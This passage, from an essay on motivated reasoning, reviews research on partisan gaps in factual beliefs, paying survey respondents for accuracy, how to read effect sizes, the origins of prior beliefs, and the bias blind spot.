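Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 55 percent in one experiment and 60 percent in the other, according to figures quoted in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. In the second experiment, the researchers also paid some people for answering "don't know", which narrowed the gap further.

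Paying for "don't know" matters because people who have no idea otherwise have to guess, and their party suggests an answer. Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and admitting ignorance pays 30 cents. A Democrat who thinks her party's preferred answer has a 25 percent chance of being right does better to say she doesn't know. If only correct answers pay, she might as well give her party's answer.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, also paid for correct answers, but let people search for information before each answer. They concluded that insincere answers widen the gaps between the parties only modestly, and that most of the disagreement is genuine. Democrats and Republicans chose different sources, and payment did not change that difference. In a follow-up on COVID-19, charging people for wrong answers did not reduce the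 disagreement.

The opportunity to search may partly explain why these results differ. People in the surveys by Prior and colleagues had to answer from memory or guess, and payment could make them do so more honestly. When people can search, a Republican and a Democrat who both want the money may look in different places and sincerely reach different answers. The questions and the years also differed, and Americans' disagreements may have become more sincere by the time of the later research.

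Some of the difference comes from what each team measured. Bullock and colleagues calculated how much payment narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, using only questions on which unpaid members of the two parties had disagreed. This choice favours questions on which chance exaggerated the unpaid gap, so the gap would tend to shrink a little even if payment had no effect.

### Insincerity, effort and ignorance

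Paying people for correct answers could narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by stopping people from supporting their side with answers they know are wrong. It could also make them think harder. A Democrat who doesn't remember the unemployment rate may assume it is high under a Republican president, and question this assumption only when she has a reason to, such as payment.

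Money and appeals reduced bias among people who knew more about politics, but made no difference among those who knew little. Insincerity fits this finding well, because people can hide an awkward fact only if they know it or can work it out. The more knowledgeable partisans were more biased only when they had no incentive. Surveys that seem to show that knowledge makes partisans see the world less accurately may therefore show partly that knowledgeable people are keener to support their side.

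The results in the table fit the idea that people thought harder better than the idea that they had been hiding the right answers. The appeal for accuracy removed about two thirds of the bias, but the share of correct answers hardly changed, when it should have risen if people had been hiding them. Errors that favoured the other party became more common, as if people had noticed that their politics were influencing their guesses and leaned the other way. Each group had only 200 to 250 people, though, so differences of a few points could be chance.

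Payment can also make disagreement look smaller than it is. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures may sincerely answer, when unpaid, that the rate is twice the official one, then give the official rate to win $2 without changing their mind.

A gap that remains when people are paid for accuracy is equally hard to interpret. The parties may really hold different beliefs, but payment can't show whether those beliefs come from different news, different judgments of whom to trust, or wishful thinking. Some people may care more about supporting their side than about earning $2. Others may want the money but have only their party to guide their guess. Peterson told PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) that on some topics the consequences of being wrong may be serious enough to shrink the gaps further.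 The review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that different answers often don't reflect sincere and considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to tell what they do reflect.

### Answers that express loyalty

Suppose Ruth knows that crime fell under a Democratic president but tells a pollster that it rose. She doesn't believe her answer, so it is neither an honest evaluation of the evidence nor a motivated belief. Owen may be furious when he sees the poll, but he and Ruth agree that crime fell. Some of the disagreement in surveys is of this kind, and it is not evidence that people reason badly about facts.

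The same thing could inflate the results of many experiments on biased judgment. A supporter of the death penalty who gives 2 out of 7 to a study with evidence against it may think the study's methods are poor, or may be using the rating to express opposition to its result. Researchers can't easily tell which by paying for accuracy, because nobody knows the correct rating. Hiding the result while people rate the study doesn't separate the two explanations either, because people who can't see the result can neither be biased by it nor use their rating to oppose it.

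Prior and colleagues see insincere answers as good news for democracy, because people who know awkward facts can use them when they form opinions and vote. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* argues, however, that real elections resemble the unpaid condition, since nobody rewards voters for being right. If voters treat the ballot as another chance to cheer for their party, the facts they privately accept may have little influence on the result.

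People do act on some partisan beliefs when their money is at stake. Prior and colleagues cite research by Gerber and Huber, who found that supporters of the winning party became more optimistic about the economy after an election and planned to spend more. Consumption rose in areas where many people had backed the winner. These people seem to have believed what they said, but it is not necessarily irrational to expect one's own party to manage the economy better.

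## How much everyday disagreement the experiments can explain

To learn what share of disagreements comes from motivated reasoning, researchers would need a representative sample of disagreements and a way to find the cause of each. Nobody appears to have done such a study. The experiments test how people respond when a psychologist hands them a study of the death penalty or a table about handguns, so they don't measure how often two colleagues disagree about a deadline, or a couple about a school, because one of them wants a particular answer.

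The study would be difficult to carry out. By the time two people are arguing, they have forgotten much of what shaped their opinions, and they can't reliably report their own motives. A disagreement can also have several causes. Suppose Ruth and Owen would agree about handguns if they read the same newspaper, and would also agree if neither of them cared about the answer. Each cause then explains the whole disagreement, so the shares due to different causes could add up to well over 100 percent.

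### Subjects that divide people

Researchers choose subjects such as guns, climate change and abortion because people are divided over them and care about the answer. This is a sensible way to find out whether a bias exists, but it can't show how common the bias is in everyday disagreements, just as a doctor can't learn how common a rare disease is by counting patients who were recruited because they have it.

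In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres criticize psychologists for drawing broad conclusions about attitudes to science from a few issues, mainly climate change, evolution and vaccination. They asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, how much they agreed with 17 statements on topics including global warming, nuclear power, genetically modified food, homeopathy and the heritability of intelligence. A separate group had already judged all 17 statements to be politically divisive.

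Political ideology correlated above 0.2 with people's answers in both samples on only two subjects, global warming and whether sex is strictly binary. For the safety of genetically modified food, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.07. Yet people disagreed a great deal about most of the statements. Party loyalty can hardly explain why Democrats disagreed with one another about modified food, or why Republicans did.

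Motives outside politics might explain some everyday disagreements. Religious people were less likely to accept evolution (correlations of −0.45 and −0.29) and more likely to believe in essential oils and detox treatments. Someone who has spent years taking homeopathic remedies also has a reason to want them to work. Pennycook and colleagues accept that they can conclude little about such motives from their data. They may also have understated the political divisions, because they measured each opinion with a single question and kept participants who failed an attention check, nearly half of the second sample, in the analysis. They report that including these participants made little difference to the correlations.

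People who reasoned well generally held more scientific beliefs. Pennycook and colleagues combined the cognitive reflection test with a questionnaire about openness to contrary evidence and a test of whether people find randomly generated sentences profound. They made 68 comparisons between these scores and beliefs on each subject, separating Democrats from Republicans in each of the two samples. Higher scores were associated with more scientific beliefs in 40 comparisons and less scientific beliefs in 6, with no clear relationship in the other 22. On vaccines, in the larger sample, the correlation was 0.46 among Democrats and 0.48 among Republicans.

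If people used their abilities to defend their party, higher scores should have correlated with belief in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans. This happened on none of the 17 subjects in the first sample and on three in the second: global warming, evolution and the big bang. For global warming, the correlation was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans. A psychologist who had studied only these three subjects could have concluded that reasoning ability increases partisan disagreement about science in general.

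Pennycook and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on climate arguments, analysing 808 and 911 people. They told about half the participants to view the arguments "through a political lens". This instruction tended to divide people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test, while people with high scores became, if anything, less divided. The result was statistically clear only in the second experiment. If able reasoners are the best at defending their party, the instruction should have divided the high scorers the most. High scorers may already have been thinking politically, which would explain why the instruction didn't divide them further, but not why they tended to become less divided.

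A later study found a larger role for politics. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, put the same 17 statements to 470 and then 512 Americans on Mechanical Turk. They grouped statements that people tended to answer alike into two scales, one for politically charged science and one for scepticism about alternative medicine. Acceptance of the politically charged science correlated at −0.65 with conservatism in both studies. This is much stronger than the earlier correlations, partly because averaging several similar questions cancels out some of the chance variation in people's answers. For scepticism about alternative medicine, the correlations were −0.34 and −0.44.

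With the two studies combined, people who did better on cognitive reflection puzzles were more sceptical of alternative medicine, whatever their politics. Liberals who did better accepted more politically charged science, while conservatives who did better accepted less. Yilmaz and Ståhl point out that motivated reasoning could cause this difference, but so could more developed prior beliefs.

They also asked people how much they valued basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. People who did better on the puzzles were more likely to accept politically charged science, but only if they valued this highly. This may be because people need to want the truth as well as be able to find it. But the effect was small and did not appear when the second study was analyzed alone, and people who already accept mainstream science may be more inclined to describe themselves as rational.

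Disagreements about contested science aren't representative of everyday ones either. Most arguments between spouses or colleagues have little to do with party loyalty, but other motives may influence them strongly. Williams lists self-serving habits that psychologists have documented, such as taking credit for successes, blaming circumstances for failures and playing down the harm one has done. Two people arguing about who does more of the housework each have a stake in the answer. Everyday disagreements could therefore involve less political bias than those in the experiments but just as much bias overall.

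### What the effect sizes mean

We cannot read the share of disagreement that is irrational directly from the correlation of 0.245 in Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis, or from the 9.3-point gap in how accurately people read tables in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment. This is true even if we set aside the influence of prior beliefs and of answers that people give only to show support for their side.

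Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, where variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. A correlation of 0.245 therefore explains 6 percent. For example, if people's ratings of studies on a ten-point scale have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the variance is 4. A correlation of 0.245 then means that welcome studies average about 5.5 and unwelcome ones about 4.5. Those half-point shifts contribute about 0.24 to the variance, which is 6 percent of 4. The other 94 percent comes from everything else that makes ratings differ, such as some people rating more generously than others.

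The 6 percent is a share of the variance in ratings, not the share of disagreements that come from bias. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control rate the same study, the one who welcomes its result will give the higher rating in about 64 pairs out of 100, and the other in about 36. The percentage also depends on who takes part. If the people within each group gave more similar ratings, with a standard deviation of 1, the same one-point gap would explain 19 percent of the variance, although nobody would be any more biased.

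The 9.3-point gap is easier to interpret because it comes from counting right and wrong answers. For example, 50 out of 100 people might read the data correctly if the answer suited their politics, and 41 if it didn't. Nobody saw both versions, so we can't tell which individuals the difference affected. The table shows two possibilities that would give the same results.

| How people would answer | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
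|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 41 | 31 |
| Right only if the answer is welcome | 9 | 19 |
| Right only if the answer is unwelcome | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong either way | 50 | 40 |

In the first case, politics determined whether 9 people answered correctly, and in the second, 29. The gap is the number of people who are right only when the correct answer is welcome minus the number who are right only when it is unwelcome, so we can infer that politics determined whether at least about 9 answers in 100 were right. The number could be higher because some people probably go against their side. For example, a supporter of gun control who expects a handgun ban to fail, and answers based on that expectation, will be right only when the data are unwelcome.

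Even an exact count of the answers that bias changed wouldn't give the share of disagreements it causes. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a policy read the same table. The one who likes the correct answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the other has a 41 percent chance. Such pairs will disagree in 50 cases out of 100, with one person right and the other wrong. If the bias disappeared and both people had a 50 percent chance, that number would stay the same. On a table this difficult, the bias hardly affects how often people disagree and mainly affects which of them is right.

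The same bias would matter much more on an easier table. If people were right 95 percent of the time when they liked the answer and 86 percent when they didn't, about 18 out of 100 pairs of opponents would disagree. If everyone were right 95 percent of the time, about 10 pairs would. So a nine-point bias could explain almost none of the disagreements about a harder table and nearly half of those about an easier one.

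### Where prior beliefs come from

The hardest problem is how to handle prior beliefs. If people formed them by reasoning from their wishes, as Stanovich suspects they often do, adjusting for them removes some of the bias the researcher is trying to measure.

Suppose Ruth and Owen start out undecided about whether concealed-carry laws work, and over the years both read the same ten studies, five on each side. Each favourable study deserves a likelihood ratio of 2 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/2, so they should both still be undecided. But Ruth dislikes the unfavourable studies and discounts them slightly, treating their ratio as 0.6, and ends up 71 percent sure that the laws work. Owen discounts the favourable studies to the same degree and ends up at 29 percent. If they then take part in an experiment and both give an eleventh study exactly the right weight, the experimenter will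 find no bias, even though bias caused their entire disagreement.

Ruth could have reached nearly the same opinion without biased reasoning. If her newspaper had reported all five favourable studies but only four of the others, and she had weighed them all correctly, she would be 67 percent sure. Williams argues that experiments on how people judge new information can't distinguish these two histories, because they don't show where people got the beliefs they already held.

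How much counts as bias can depend heavily on whether wishes or honest learning produced people's prior beliefs. In Celniker's two larger experiments, most of what preferences and prior beliefs explained was common to both. If wishes produced the beliefs, most of what the two explained counts as bias, but very little of it does if the beliefs came from honest learning. The distinction matters less for the tables, where most of the political gap remained after adjusting for prior beliefs.

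The fullest case for honest learning builds on Levy's view that people's trust in their sources is usually reasonable. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022) applies this view to beliefs that contradict widely available expert opinion, such as climate change denial. Other people's opinions are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust the rest of the evidence. On this view, people who reject climate science have trusted unreliable sources, like a tourist who gets lost because a prankster has altered the map.

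Some of Levy's evidence suggests that people don't hold their political opinions firmly enough to be protecting them. Before a Swedish election, researchers asked people to mark how far they agreed with various policies on a 100-millimetre line. They then secretly moved some of the marks, typically by about 36 millimetres, and asked people to explain their answers. Participants noticed only 22 percent of the changes, and more than 90 percent of participants defended at least one opinion they hadn't given. Those who said they were more engaged in politics were no better at noticing. These results count somewhat against the view that people reason to protect their political identity, although few people's identity depends on a single policy.

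Levy also thinks people often settle what they believe by asking what others like them believe. This could help explain why American opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 60 percent in 2004 to 31 percent in 2019, with shifts in every generation. But people who wanted to fit in would also change their minds when those around them did, so the decline fits both accounts. *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust* (2023), a commentary on the book, accepts that social cues can serve as evidence but concludes that Levy fails to reduce the political to the epistemic.

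Simulations show that differences in trust can be enough to keep people from agreeing. In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, one scientist thinks a new method is 60 percent likely to be better than the old one, and another thinks it is 30 percent likely. The first tries it and gets a good result, which raises their estimates to 88 and 45 percent. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will trust the first one's next result even less. Across all the settings they tried, half of the simulated communities split permanently, 40 percent agreed on the truth and 10 percent agreed on the wrong answer. Without mistrust, every community reached agreement. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings. The simulations also don't show how often mistrust has this effect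 among real people.

The best evidence that wishes can create beliefs comes from experiments that randomly assign people to argue for a conclusion. According to Williams, people's beliefs quickly shift towards the side they have to defend, even if they had no prior stake in it. Random assignment rules out differences in earlier beliefs or trusted sources as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that people are persuaded by the arguments they collect for their side and fail to allow for how they collected them. The experiments still provide roughly the evidence Stanovich needs, because a belief acquired this way would look like an ordinary prior belief in the next experiment.

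Williams also cites research finding that partisans follow the news more closely when it is good for their party, and that heavy coverage of an event often informs only the partisans who welcome it. Trust alone doesn't easily explain this, because someone who trusts a newspaper and wants the truth should also read it when the news is bad for their party. People who skip bad news may still judge what they do read fairly, so wishes and honest learning can both contribute to the same belief. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to track people from before they had an opinion, recording what they read, whom they trusted and what they hoped was true.

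### Seeing bias in other people

Without such research, people have to rely on their own impressions of why others disagree with them, and psychologists have found that these impressions tend to be unflattering. One explanation is naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is and that any other open-minded person would see it the same way. As Beattie and Beattie (2023) summarize the theory in *Political polarization*, people who assume this can explain disagreement only by concluding that others are biased, are lazy or irrational, or don't have the same information.

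People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the biased assimilation that Lord and colleagues had studied. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves at 5.05 on average and their classmates at 5.85. Both averages can't be right, because they describe the same group. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar results.

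Vanity doesn't fully explain this, because the second class rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people eventually notice these failings in themselves but don't notice most biases as they occur. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), add that other people can seem biased to us merely because their judgments differ from ours.

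People rate themselves as less biased than others, which can't be true on average, but the ratings don't show whether they overestimate other people's bias or underestimate their own. Pronin, Lin and Ross cite other studies in which people exaggerated how much others act from self-interest or claim undeserved credit. Democrats and Republicans each told Ditto and colleagues that the other side was far more biased, but the experiments found almost no difference between them. At least one side must have been badly wrong about the difference, and probably both were.

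People misjudge their opponents in other ways too. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* describes research in which Democrats and Republicans wrongly assumed that love motivates their own side and hate motivates the other, and greatly overestimated how much their opponents disliked them. According to *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, each side also exaggerates how far the other's moral aims differ from its own. Some of that exaggeration arises because people imagine typical members of their own side as more extreme than they really are.

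Beattie and Beattie suspect people overlook differences in information because they assume others know what they know. They asked 449 people at protests in Hong Kong and 201 American partisans about recent news stories, such as one about a protester's petrol bomb burning a police officer. People on both sides overestimated how many of their opponents had heard the stories their own side's media covered. If Owen thinks Ruth has read the same reports he has, he is more likely to blame her character for the disagreement.

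But people don't always overlook ignorance. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* cites a study in which participants thought that people who disagreed with them knew less. The two findings are compatible, because Owen could think Ruth is generally ignorant and still assume she has heard about the story that was on his front page all week.

It is less clear that thinking about what opponents know makes people kinder to them. When Beattie and Beattie described a single opponent to each participant, those who read about an informed opponent and those who read about an uninformed one gave similar judgments. Participants who compared both kinds of opponent judged the uninformed ones more favourably. In a final study, people who first read about how gaps in knowledge can lead to disagreement also judged an opponent more favourably. Their kinder judgment wasn't necessarily more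 accurate, since some opponents know the same facts and are still biased.
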